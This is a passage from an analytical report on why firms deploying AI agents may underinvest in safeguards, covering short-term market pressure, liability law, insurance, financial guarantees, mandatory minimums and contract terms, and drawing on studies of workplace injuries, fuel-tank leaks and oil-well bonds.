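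Large, well-run companies may attract more analysts, so Bradley and colleagues also studied 16 closures and mergers of brokerage firms, which can cause a company to lose an analyst for reasons unrelated to the company. The injury rate at companies that lost coverage rose by about 33% compared with similar workplaces.

The estimated effect of losing an analyst to a merger seems too large. Even the largest estimate in the study's main analysis implies that a company going from ten analysts to nine would have about 1% more injuries. It is hard to see why losing one to a merger would have over 30 times that effect, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

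The same data also support Caskey and Ozel's finding. When Bradley and colleagues added a measure of whether a firm had just met its forecast, injuries were still higher at firms that had just met it and still lower at firms with more analysts. Outside scrutiny can therefore make a firm safer in general, even though a forecast it is about to miss makes it more dangerous for a time. The published abstract of *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* says analysts matter more at firms with weak internal governance, which fits the idea that they do some of the monitoring that the board should do.

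In a private equity buyout, an investment firm buys all the shares of a listed company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and the company no longer has to meet quarterly forecasts. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compared workplaces of US companies bought out between 1997 and 2007 with similar workplaces elsewhere. Injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% from the four years before a buyout to the four years after it. Government inspectors who arrived without notice also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just reporting fewer injuries.

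After buyouts, injuries fell more at companies that had been covered by many analysts or had shareholders who traded often. Injuries didn't change at companies that were already private before the buyout, although that sample was small. Both results are what we would expect if buyouts free managers from impatient investors. A former private equity executive told the researchers that owners sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment".

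But the new owners also collected more data and watched operations more closely, which could have reduced injuries even if they were no more patient than the previous owners. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018), an earlier draft, linked the decline in injuries to relief from market pressure, but by 2020 the researchers called conclusions about decision horizons speculative. Closer monitoring would also explain why injuries rise when a company loses one analyst but fall when a buyout removes them all, because the buyout replaces the analysts with an owner who has more information and more power.

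Private ownership doesn't guarantee safety. Injuries fell less after buyouts that used more debt. *Profit Over Safety* (2022), by the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, which campaigns on the industry's conduct, describes a company that cleans food-processing plants. After the investment firm Blackstone bought it in 2018, OSHA investigated at least four amputations and three deaths among its workers. One company in dangerous work can't overturn an average across many buyouts, but it shows how serious the exceptions can be.

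### Whether listed companies are too impatient in general

Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about whether stock markets make companies neglect the future. Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, is sceptical because critics have made this accusation since about 1980, yet American corporate profits have stayed high. If the critics were right, profits should have suffered by now. Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, points out that spending on research has grown, although impatient investors would be expected to discourage it.

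John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist found that private American companies invest more than similar listed ones and increase investment more when their opportunities improve. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to profit news. *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?* reports that research on whether markets are short-sighted is mixed.

The sceptics' evidence is less reassuring about safety than about investment in general. Firms can earn high profits while spending too little on safety if workers and customers bear much of the resulting loss. Investors can also see a company's research budget in its accounts and reward it, but they usually can't see what it spends on safety. They could therefore value research correctly and still give managers a reason to cut safety training.

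### What applies to firms that use AI

Many firms that deploy AI have no traded shares or analysts following them, so the studies of profit forecasts don't apply to them directly. The evidence on cash shortages probably applies better, since small private firms often have less access to funding than the listed companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample. If such a firm lacks an access-control system, a shortage of cash may be a bigger reason than its managers' focus on short-term results.

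Public bodies have annual budgets and targets, which can put them under short-term pressure even without shareholders. UCLA Anderson Review mentions a study of Chinese state-owned companies that emitted more toxic gas when under pressure to meet profit goals. A public hospital or city council doesn't exist to make a profit, but it could similarly cut human review near the end of a financial year to stay within its budget or meet a target.

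Some deployers may be limited more by a shortage of qualified staff than by money. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes interviews with 40 security executives and managers in healthcare, finance, retail and government, and concludes that their answers contradict the evidence of underinvestment. *Cybersecurity Cost of Quality* (2017) cites a similar finding that qualified security staff were much harder to find than funding. Organisations that employ a security executive probably take security more seriously than most, so these answers don't show that smaller deployers have enough money. But a firm that can't hire competent reviewers will have a low safety budget even if it is willing to wait for returns.

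The injury studies suggest that short-term pressure has a real but moderate effect on listed deployers. If failures cost a firm $400,000 in a normal year, a 5% to 15% increase would add $20,000 to $60,000 in a year when it was struggling to meet a forecast. In the earlier model of a firm with fairly durable safeguards, demanding an 80% return instead of 10% raised the yearly loss by 66%. This isn't comparable with the 5% to 15% increase, because the injury studies compare firms or periods with more and less pressure, so they can't detect the effect of a payback limit that a firm applies every year. They leave open whether such limits lead to serious underspending.

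Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplining Digital Risk*, used confidential European Central Bank data to identify banks that invest too little in cybersecurity for the risks they face. A regulator with similar data on AI could compare safety spending directly with profit targets, debt and managers' pay, rather than use advertising and research budgets as proxies.

A study would also need to examine what firms allow their AI systems to do. Suppose a deployer's agent sends every payment above $1,000 to a person for review, and each review costs $4. If the firm raises the limit to $5,000 in November and avoids 50,000 reviews by the end of December, it adds $200,000 to that year's profit before tax. The agent's logs would record the change, so a researcher could check whether approval limits tend to rise in the last two months of the financial year, as tracking did in Chang's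 sample.

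## Liability, insurance, financial guarantees and mandatory minimums

Legislatures, courts and insurers can raise a deployer's safety spending in four ways. They can lengthen its horizon, so that it accepts a safeguard with a two-year payback. They can turn a loss that may come years later into a cost the firm pays this year. They can increase the share of the loss the firm bears. Or they can require the spending, whether or not the firm expects it to pay off.

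Which of these measures works depends on why the firm spends too little. A deployer that already expects to bear every loss, but rejects the $400,000 monitoring system because of a one-year payback limit, will still reject it under stricter liability. If a patient deployer expects others to bear most of the losses, lengthening its horizon won't lead it to buy the system either. A legal requirement makes both firms buy the system, but it also makes a third firm, whose AI does nothing dangerous, buy it.

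| Measure | Main way it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Raises the share of the loss the firm bears | Victims who can identify the firm, win and collect |
| Insurance priced by risk | Turns a later loss into a yearly cost | An insurer that can see the firm's safeguards |
| Compulsory insurance or a financial guarantee | Does the same, and makes firms pay for harm they could otherwise escape through bankruptcy | Cover large enough for the harm |
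| Mandatory minimum or legal duty | Requires the spending | A regulator that sets a sensible level and checks it |

None of these measures directly makes a manager more patient.

### Lawsuits that arrive after the payback limit

Suppose the $300,000 a year that the monitoring system saves consists entirely of damages that the deployer would otherwise pay four years after each failure. At a 10% discount rate, $300,000 due in four years is worth about $205,000 today, and the monitoring system only about breaks even. At 80%, it is worth about $29,000. That is less than the system's yearly running cost of $100,000, so the firm wouldn't operate the system even if it got the system for free. A firm that ignores everything after its one-year payback limit counts none of the damages.

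Courts often add interest for the time between the harm and the judgment. Interest of 10% a year would restore the full incentive for a firm that discounts at 10%. For a firm that discounts at 80%, courts would have to multiply the damages by about 10.5.

Many victims also never sue, or sue and lose. If victims recover a quarter of the harm on average, the impatient firm counts only about $7,000 of a $300,000 loss. Legislators can raise the share that victims recover by making it easier to sue, but the firm will still discount the added damages because it would pay them later.

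A lawsuit brings legal fees and bad publicity at once, and accounting standards generally require a company to record an expected payout as soon as the payout is probable and it can estimate the amount. A pending case can therefore reduce this year's profit. But these costs arise only after something has gone wrong, so a deployer running an unsafe agent that hasn't yet failed has none to record.

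### Who can make a deployer pay

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects without proof that they were careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology makes proof too difficult. Victims normally have three years to sue after learning of the harm. The manufacturer's liability ends ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

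The directive affects most deployers only indirectly. A deployer counts as a manufacturer if it builds the system, sells it under its own name or substantially modifies it. A bank that rents a finished chatbot usually does none of these. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so people can't claim under it when an AI system wrongly refuses them a loan.

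A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have done more to help people sue careless deployers. Under the 2022 draft, courts could have presumed that a deployer's fault caused the AI system's harmful output, if the victim proved the fault and met certain other conditions. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Victims must now rely on national law, under which they usually have to prove both fault and cause. This is hard when several firms contributed to the failure, as in the purchasing agent example.

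The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, but older laws on discrimination, contracts and negligence apply to firms that use AI. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a government claim that its software had automatically rejected more than 200 job applicants in 2020 because of their age. That was at most about $1,800 per applicant, paid about three years after the rejections. In November 2023, families of elderly patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over its alleged use of an algorithm to end their care. A judge ruled 15 months later, in February 2025, that some of their claims could proceed.

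Under a California statute in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case. Air Canada made a similar argument before a Canadian tribunal after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

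Deployers are therefore liable for much of what their AI systems do, but the payments in these cases were late, small or both. A large class action could cost a deployer far more, but a firm with a one-year horizon would have little reason to prepare for one until someone filed it.

### How a premium brings the loss forward

Insurance replaces an uncertain later loss with a known yearly premium. In the earlier example, the firm has an 8% yearly chance of a $5 million failure, and monitoring reduces it to 2%. Suppose an insurer covers the whole loss and aims to pay out 80% of its premiums in claims. It would charge $500,000 a year without monitoring and $125,000 with it. Monitoring would then save the firm $375,000 a year in premiums, and a finance chief who doubted the 8% estimate could still see that saving in the insurer's prices.

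After running costs, the firm gains $275,000 a year and recovers its $400,000 in about 17 months. A firm with a one-year payback limit would still reject the investment, because the discount makes the saving certain and somewhat larger but the firm must wait for it.

Insurance could come closest to lengthening a firm's horizon if the insurer bought the system itself and added the cost to the premium, which would remove the deployer's wait for payback. Spread over five years at 10% interest, the $400,000 comes to about $105,500 a year. The deployer would pay nothing upfront and be about $170,000 better off in the first year, so even a very strict payback limit would not block the purchase.

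A financial guarantee is money or cover that a firm arranges before it starts operating, to pay for later harm. The firm can deposit cash or buy a bond from a surety company, which promises to pay if the firm doesn't. Unlike an insurer, the surety can then try to recover the money from the firm, so it charges risky firms more, asks them for collateral or turns them away. The firm pays a yearly fee for a bond, whereas a deposit ties up capital. For a firm that demands an 80% return, a $1 million deposit costs $800,000 a year in forgone returns, so impatient firms will strongly prefer the bond.

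California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to show that they could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. Firms that use AI agents for payments or insurance claims face no comparable general rule. The best evidence on what such a rule might do comes from the regulation of fuel tanks and oil wells.

### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

Since the late 1980s, US law has required owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to show that they can pay for leaks. Many states set up public funds to help them do this. Owners paid a flat fee, typically $100 per tank a year, regardless of the tank's age or condition, and a fuel tax covered most of the rest.

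Michigan's state fund for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares leaks in the three states over 14 years. After the change, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% in Michigan relative to the other two states. The paper estimates that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks in eight years, which saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

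Private insurers based premiums on risk. In one insurer's 2004 price list, yearly premiums ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A previous leak added 10% to 20% to the premium.

The comparison is fairly convincing because nearly every owner used the state fund where one existed, so careful owners didn't sort themselves into private insurance. Michigan also expected more leaks than its neighbours. Privately insured owners might have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums, but Yin and colleagues think this unlikely. Owners risked a fine of $11,000 a day for failing to report a leak, and buyers normally tested the soil before buying a station.

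However, the premium discounts were too small to make a better tank worthwhile for an impatient owner. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a single-walled one. At the listed premiums, recovering the difference would take roughly 15 to 17 years. Discounted at 5% over 30 years, the premium savings were worth more than $5,300, which would justify the better tank for a patient owner but not for one with a 15-month payback limit, like the typical factory in Anderson and Newell's study.

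Leaks fell anyway, probably because insurance affected old tanks much more. In 1997, two insurers charged $3,800 and $5,610 a year for a station with three unprotected steel tanks from 1975, compared with $825 and $1,320 for a new system. A third insurer refused to cover the old tanks. If every insurer refused, the owner could not legally stay open, so refusal worked like a mandatory minimum. Owners could also avoid the premium on an old tank by closing it. The study is therefore good evidence that compulsory private insurance can reduce accidents, but it doesn't show that a discount alone can overcome a short payback limit.

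Insurance may also reduce risks that a regulator can't. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*, argue that fines after a storage tank leaks have little effect on small firms, which can declare bankruptcy, and that firms ignore rules on how to manage the risk. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has more reason than an overstretched inspector to check the tank.

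### Oil and gas wells in Texas

Texas tested a financial guarantee on oil and gas producers, most of which were small enough to escape their liabilities easily. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) describes this "judgment-proof problem", in which a firm takes risks whose damage it couldn't pay for, because bankruptcy would cancel the debt. Four in five Texan producers had revenue below about $1.05 million a year, and the cleanup after a serious accident could easily cost more than they owned.

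A 2001 law required all producers to post a bond or similar guarantee. Each firm had to comply when it renewed its yearly licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when the rule began to apply to them. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this timing to separate the effect of the rule from changes in the oil market. The table gives results from the paper's online appendix.

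| Outcome | Change after the bond requirement |
|---|---|
| Firms leaving the industry | Up from about 10% to 16% in the year the rule took effect |
| Abandoned, unplugged wells per lease, among firms that left | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules per lease | Down 25% |
| Well blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of firms | Down about 5% |

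The share of firms leaving the industry rose most among the smallest fifth, from 16.5% the year before to 28% that year, while it stayed at about 7% among the largest fifth. The blowout figures are less certain than the others because they cover the whole state, so they can't show whether the bonded small firms were the ones that improved.

The rule worked both by removing dangerous firms and by making firms more careful. Small producers with the worst environmental records left, and most of their production moved to larger firms with better records. Requiring a guarantee for AI could similarly drive out some small deployers. Whether that would make AI safer depends on whether larger deployers have fewer accidents for the same amount of work, which nobody has measured.

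A guarantee can also exclude firms that do no harm. A surety adds the cost of assessing each applicant to its fee, so a small, careful firm may pay much more than the damage it is expected to cause, or find no surety willing to cover it. This problem would be worse for AI because sureties have few past accidents on which to base a price.

Firms may try to avoid a guarantee by moving the risk to another firm. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil companies often transfer low-revenue wells to firms with lower revenue, and that transferred wells are less likely to be plugged. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) reports that the data come from four states, including Texas. Some transfers may simply move a well to an operator with lower costs. But a deployer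 could avoid a guarantee in the same way, by moving a risky agent into a thinly funded subsidiary or hiring a small contractor to run it. To prevent this, a regulator would have to base the guarantee on what the agent can do, not on the size of the firm that runs it.

Guarantees also depend on political support. In June 2026, the US Interior Department proposed cutting the bond for drilling on federal land from $500,000 to $25,000, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Administration to Slash Oil-Drilling Bond Amount by 95%*. Drillers would save money immediately, but taxpayers might not have to pay to plug the extra abandoned wells until many years later.

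### When insurance lowers safety spending

Insurance can also make a firm less careful. If an insurer pays for every failure and charges the same premium whatever the firm does, the firm gains nothing from a safeguard. The Gordon–Loeb model of security investment can show how much this matters. Let V be the yearly loss without safeguards, and let φ be the share of any risk reduction that the insurer passes on as a lower premium. A fully insured firm then does best to spend:

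z = (√(φαV) − 1) / α

As before, α measures how effective spending is. The firm spends nothing if the result is negative. The table assumes that V is $1 million and that the first $100,000 of spending halves the loss.

| Share of risk reduction that lowers the premium | Firm's safety spending | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $216,000 | $316,000 |
| 50% | $124,000 | $447,000 |
| 25% | $58,000 | $632,000 |
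| 10% or less | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The same formula describes an uninsured firm that bears only a share φ of the losses. Compulsory insurance therefore raises safety spending when the insurer passes on a larger share of the savings from reduced risk than the share of losses the firm would have borne uninsured. A deployer whose assets would cover only a tenth of the harm it might do spends nothing on safety when uninsured, but $124,000 if its insurer passes on half of those savings. The same insurance cuts spending from $216,000 to $124,000 at a large bank that would otherwise have paid for all the harm it caused. The model leaves out deductibles, the part of each loss that the policyholder still pays, which give the bank a further reason to be careful.

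This helps to explain why compulsory cover worked for small oil producers and petrol stations. Many of them would otherwise have paid for little of the damage they caused, and insurers could learn a lot about a tank from its age and material. An AI agent is harder to inspect, because an insurer can read a deployer's written policies but can't easily tell whether the people who approve the agent's actions are paying attention.

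### AI policies and exclusions in 2026

Some insurers have responded to this uncertainty by refusing to cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader clause that excludes almost any use of AI from policies such as those that protect directors.

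When insurers exclude AI accidents from general policies, the effect on a deployer depends on its assets. A large firm whose policy used to cover these accidents at no extra charge now pays for them itself, so it has more reason to prevent them. A small firm may carry on without cover and leave its victims uncompensated if it goes bankrupt. Neither firm receives a premium from which it could judge how risky its agent is.

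Specialist insurers have started to fill the gap. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London market for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. The American start-up AIUC combines insurance for AI agents with its own safety standard and audits. In terms of the model, an audit raises φ because it lets the insurer reward safeguards it would otherwise miss.

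These insurers still have few claims to show them which safeguards work. They may therefore give discounts for things that are easy to verify, such as certificates, and deployers will then buy those first. Insurance is also voluntary for most deployers, so the firms that could avoid the most liability through bankruptcy have the least reason to buy it.

### A 2% minimum in a simulated market

Lawmakers can skip these calculations by ordering firms to spend a minimum amount. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, tested this in a simulation of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. It starts with 5,000 companies, 50 criminal groups and 200 insurers. Each round represents about a year and goes as follows:

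1. Each company spends on security, buys insurance or does neither, whichever gives it the lowest expected loss for that round.
2. Each criminal group picks 100 companies at random and attacks those that look profitable, if it can afford to.
3. A company that fails to stop an attack pays the ransom and the cost of recovery. An insured company pays only its deductible.

The chance that a company stops an attack is erf(25x), where x is its security spending as a share of its wealth. This chance rises quickly, then levels off toward 1. Spending 1% of wealth stops 28% of attacks, which matches averages from industry surveys. A third of the spending buys equipment that loses 40% of its value each round, and the rest lasts only one round.

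| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Voluntary spending | Companies lose all their wealth in each of 100 runs |
| 1% minimum | They still lose everything, but most of it goes on security |
| 2% minimum | Attacks soon stop, and companies keep a sizeable part of their wealth |
| 3% to 5% minimum | Attacks soon stop, but companies spend more than they need to |
| Compulsory insurance | Companies lose everything and have weaker security than with no policy |
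| Insurance sold without profit | More companies buy insurance, but they still lose everything |

Companies spent less on security in total under the 2% minimum than under the 1% minimum, because the attacks ended early. Judging by the formulas, the difference is so sharp because an attack on an average company stops being profitable once companies block about 54% of attacks. Spending 1% blocks far fewer than that at first, while spending 2% blocks about 52% in the first round and about 71% after the lasting equipment has built up. Hastings and Sethumadhavan add that the criminals start out fairly poor, and under the 2% rule they never get rich enough to attack well-defended companies.

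Compulsory insurance fails in the simulation because it covers losses without making attacks less profitable. The simulation also leaves out harm to third parties, so it omits the case where compulsory insurance helps most, when a firm would otherwise not compensate its victims. The result is no reason to doubt the findings from Michigan and Texas.

Each company in the simulation also considers only the coming round, even though some of its purchases last longer. Hastings and Sethumadhavan call the companies' choices "perfect play", but looking one round ahead is close to a one-year payback limit. A more patient company would buy more security, though it would still ignore the benefit to others of driving criminals out of business. The simulation therefore can't show how much of the underspending comes from short horizons and how much from losses that fall on others. The code is public, so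 somebody could rerun it with patient companies to find out.

The total losses come partly from the assumption that companies never earn anything. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let wealth grow by 1% or more a round, companies spent almost nothing on security and still grew faster than criminals could rob them. They decline to draw strong conclusions from this version, but it shows that the case for a mandatory minimum depends heavily on how the model is set up.

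For AI, the simulation is most relevant to fraudsters who trick agents into making payments, since they may also give up if most deployers are hard to cheat. Accidents have no attacker to discourage, so no level of spending would make them suddenly stop. The 2% figure doesn't apply to AI either. The simulation bases wealth on annual revenue. For the median firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey, 2% of revenue would be $920,000, while its planned spending on AI was $35,000.

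### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

Existing laws mostly require particular activities rather than a minimum budget. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to provide human oversight, monitor the system, keep records, report serious incidents immediately, ensure that the data they feed in are suitable, and tell workers and other affected people that the system is in use. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions on oversight and monitoring, according to the text published by the European Commission.

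These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Annex III doesn't include agents that pay suppliers, so many costly failures will remain outside these duties.

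Systems already in use on those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that plans to use AI in hiring therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then to postpone any redesign that might count as significant, even one that would make the system safer.

A duty also has to be enforced to change an impatient firm's decision. Under Article 99 of the Act, a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, and the 2026 regulation extended this to somewhat larger firms. A company with a turnover of €40 million could pay at most €1.2 million. If it had a 5% chance of receiving that fine each year, its expected fine would be €60,000 a year.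 Many safeguards cost more than that, so a firm that compares only these costs would ignore the duty.

Colorado planned to go further than most American states. Its 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of some high-risk systems to manage those systems' risks, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

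Colorado's replacement law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Firms that use automated tools for important decisions about people must inform them and keep records. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that people who receive an adverse decision can correct wrong information and, in some cases, ask a person to reconsider the decision. Many industries are exempt, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

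The new law therefore moves spending from prevention to correction. A firm can put off paying reviewers until somebody complains, which suits firms with short payback horizons. But complaints could also make the firm notice errors sooner, and a firm that makes many mistakes will have more reviews to pay for. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, the law also voids contract terms under which one party compensates another for the other's own violations. A deployer can't use such a term to pass the cost of its own violation to its supplier.

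The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to large developers of the most advanced models. A firm that only rents such a model has no safety duties under these laws, although it may benefit from what the developer must publish.

### Box-ticking and slower adoption

When a law requires an activity, firms can comply on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that some teams present an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Real evidence would name the reviewer, state what they can decide and when they must step in, and record what happened when the system went wrong. Many medium-sized companies have a record-keeping policy but can't show that it covers their AI logs.

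A payback limit makes this worse, because paperwork is the quickest way to remove the risk of a fine. A regulator can respond by testing whether the reviews work. For example, an inspector could insert known errors into an agent's output and count how many the reviewers catch. That would cost more than reading a firm's review policy, but it would expose firms whose reviewers approve everything.

A fixed spending minimum is a cruder tool because deployers face such different risks. Suppose every deployer had to spend at least $100,000 a year on safety, and that this amount halved its expected loss. A firm whose agent pays suppliers, with an expected loss of $1 million a year without safety spending, would gain about $117,000 a year if it had been spending only $50,000. A firm whose agent drafts internal reports, with an expected loss of $80,000 a year without safety spending, would be $60,000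 a year worse off if it had been spending nothing. If the agent's annual profit had been less than $60,000, the firm would stop using AI. In Tsoy's model of competing deployers, a very strict minimum can also make firms give up AI.

Slower adoption can be beneficial. In Choi's model, a firm that escapes most of its losses deploys too much AI, so a rule that made it deploy less could do more good than one that made it spend more on security. The Texas bond requirement had a similar benefit, because some of the oil production it ended may have done more harm than good. A regulator can get more of this benefit by tying the requirement to what an AI system is allowed to do. A firm could then avoid most of the cost by giving its agent read-only access, and would have to pay for stronger safeguards only if it let the agent move money or change records.

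## Contracts, executive pay and budget rules

Firms can also change their incentives without a new law. A deployer can sign a contract that makes its supplier share later losses, or find a contractor to pay for a safeguard upfront. The deployer's board can change how the firm pays managers and how its finance department approves projects. Changing these pay and approval rules is the most direct way to lengthen managers' horizons, which liability and insurance do not change.

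### Who pays when a supplier's system fails

A contract between a deployer and its AI supplier can divide later losses in several ways.

| Term | What the supplier agrees to |
|---|---|
| Warranty | The system will meet a stated standard, or the supplier will fix it or refund the fee |
| Indemnity | The supplier will cover certain claims that outsiders bring against the deployer |
| Service credit | The next bill will be lower if the service falls below a stated level, such as 99.9% availability |
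| Holdback | The deployer will pay part of the price only after the system has run safely for an agreed time |
| Outcome pricing | The deployer will pay only for tasks the system completes |

The value of a warranty or indemnity depends on the contract's liability cap, which is the most the supplier must pay in total. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms capped liability, with some exceptions, at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Both companies promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims, but that doesn't help a deployer whose agent pays the wrong company.

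Suppose a deployer rents an agent for $120,000 a year and a failure would cost the deployer $5 million. If the contract caps liability at twelve months' fees, the supplier pays at most $120,000, or 2.4% of the loss, and only if the deployer can show that the supplier broke the contract. At an 8% yearly chance of failure, the supplier's expected cost is at most $9,600 a year, while the deployer's is at least $390,400. The median firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey has an AI budget of $35,000, so under the same cap it could recover at most about $35,000, even if it spent its whole budget on one supplier.

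A cap on the supplier's liability is reasonable because the supplier can't see which databases each customer opens to the agent. Without a cap, it would have to charge every customer for the risks that careless customers take. The cap also leaves most of the loss with the deployer, which controls what the agent may do. But it gives the supplier little reason to fix faults that only the supplier can fix.

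An indemnity can reduce safety spending, as flat-premium insurance does, if the deployer no longer pays for losses caused by its own carelessness. Contracts also do little about losses that the law leaves with outsiders. If neither firm has to compensate a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects, an indemnity between them doesn't cover the applicant's loss.

Public buyers have more bargaining power than small companies, but their standard terms mostly cover how an AI system works rather than who pays when it fails. The model clauses that the European Commission's procurement community updated in March 2025 cover risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, and leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract. In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to seek contract terms that let them keep monitoring an AI system after buying it, and encouraged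 performance-based contracts.

### Holdbacks and outcome pricing

With a holdback, the deployer doesn't have to collect damages, because it already has the money. Suppose a supplier sells an agent for $1 million, and the deployer holds back $200,000 until the agent has run for a year without a serious failure. If better engineering would lower the yearly chance of failure from 8% to 2%, the supplier's expected forfeit falls from $16,000 to $4,000, a gain of only $12,000. If the holdback instead covers a common, minor failure, and better engineering lowers its chance from 60% to 10%, the supplier gains $100,000.

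Holdbacks also cost more when the supplier is impatient. A supplier that requires a 10% annual return loses about $18,000 by waiting a year for its $200,000, while one that requires 80% loses about $89,000. The second supplier will try to add that loss to the price. A young company that is short of cash may refuse the contract.

With outcome pricing, the supplier earns nothing when its system fails to do the job. The software company Intercom, for example, introduced its customer-service agent Fin at 99 cents per resolved conversation. A conversation can count as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for more help, so a convincing wrong answer may earn the same fee as a right one. The supplier therefore loses its fee for failures the deployer can see at once, but not for those discovered after billing.

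### Paying for safeguards out of savings

Energy companies have long used energy performance contracts to get around short payback limits. A contractor pays for new boilers or lighting, and the customer repays the contractor from the savings on its energy bills. They first agree on how much energy the building would have used without the work. Each year they measure actual use, adjust for weather and changes in how people use the building, and count the difference as savings. In another version, the customer borrows the money itself and the contractor makes up any shortfall in the savings.

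The results have been fairly good, but they depend on how savings are measured. In 2015, the US Government Accountability Office found that contractors on federal projects generally reported achieving the savings they had promised, but some of these figures were too high because agencies had changed how they used the equipment after signing. Such changes can be large. In Ryan's experiment in Gujarat, the audited plants ran their equipment longer, so a contractor paid only from lower electricity bills would probably have earned nothing.

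Under the same arrangement, the $400,000 monitoring system would meet any payback limit. Financing it over four years at 10% costs about $126,000 a year, against net savings of $200,000. The deployer pays nothing upfront and gains about $74,000 in the first year.

| | Bought outright | Financed over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront cost | $400,000 | $0 |
| Net gain in each of years 1 to 4 | $200,000 | $73,800 |
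| Net gain in year 5 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Worth today at 10% | $358,000 | $358,000 |
| Worth today at 80% | −$163,000 | $94,000 |

Financing makes no difference to a firm that discounts at 10%, but it makes a bad investment worthwhile for a firm that demands an 80% return. A lender may want more than 10%, since it couldn't resell a half-used monitoring system if the deployer went bankrupt. The contractor could charge up to about 35% interest before the yearly payments exceeded the savings.

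Financing wouldn't help much if the deployer kept only a small share of the savings. In the earlier version where most of the loss falls on others, the deployer gains only $20,000 a year after running costs, so it would lose about $106,000 a year by accepting the deal. Some finance departments may also count the loan as part of the firm's investment and apply the payback limit anyway. A monthly subscription might avoid this, because small firms already buy most of their AI that way.

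### Accidents have no meter

The contractor in this example gets a fixed payment, so the deployer still bears the risk that the monitoring doesn't work. To move that risk to the contractor, as an energy performance contract does, the two sides would have to measure how many failures the monitoring prevented.

A deployer can't directly measure how well a contractor's monitoring system works, but it can offer a bonus for four years without a failure. Suppose a working system lowers the yearly chance of a $5 million failure from 8% to 2% and costs the contractor $50,000 more to install than a useless one. The contractor then has a 92.2% chance of earning the bonus with the working system and a 71.6% chance with the useless one. Because the working system raises that chance by only 20.6 percentage points, the bonus must exceed about $243,000 to justify the contractor's extra cost.

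Reductions in small, frequent losses are easier to measure. If an AI agent handles thousands of refunds a week, the retailer can count improper refunds before and after it adds a safeguard, and pay the contractor a share of the reduction. The two sides would need to adjust for changes in the number and size of refunds, as energy contractors adjust for weather.

For rare failures, the deployer could instead pay the contractor for results it can measure. For example, it might insert 200 false invoices into the agent's work each year and pay for each one the monitoring catches. The contractor would then have a reason to detect only that kind of invoice, so the deployer would have to keep changing the test. This is a proposal, and such contracts have no track record for AI safeguards comparable to their record for energy.

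### What CEOs do when their shares vest

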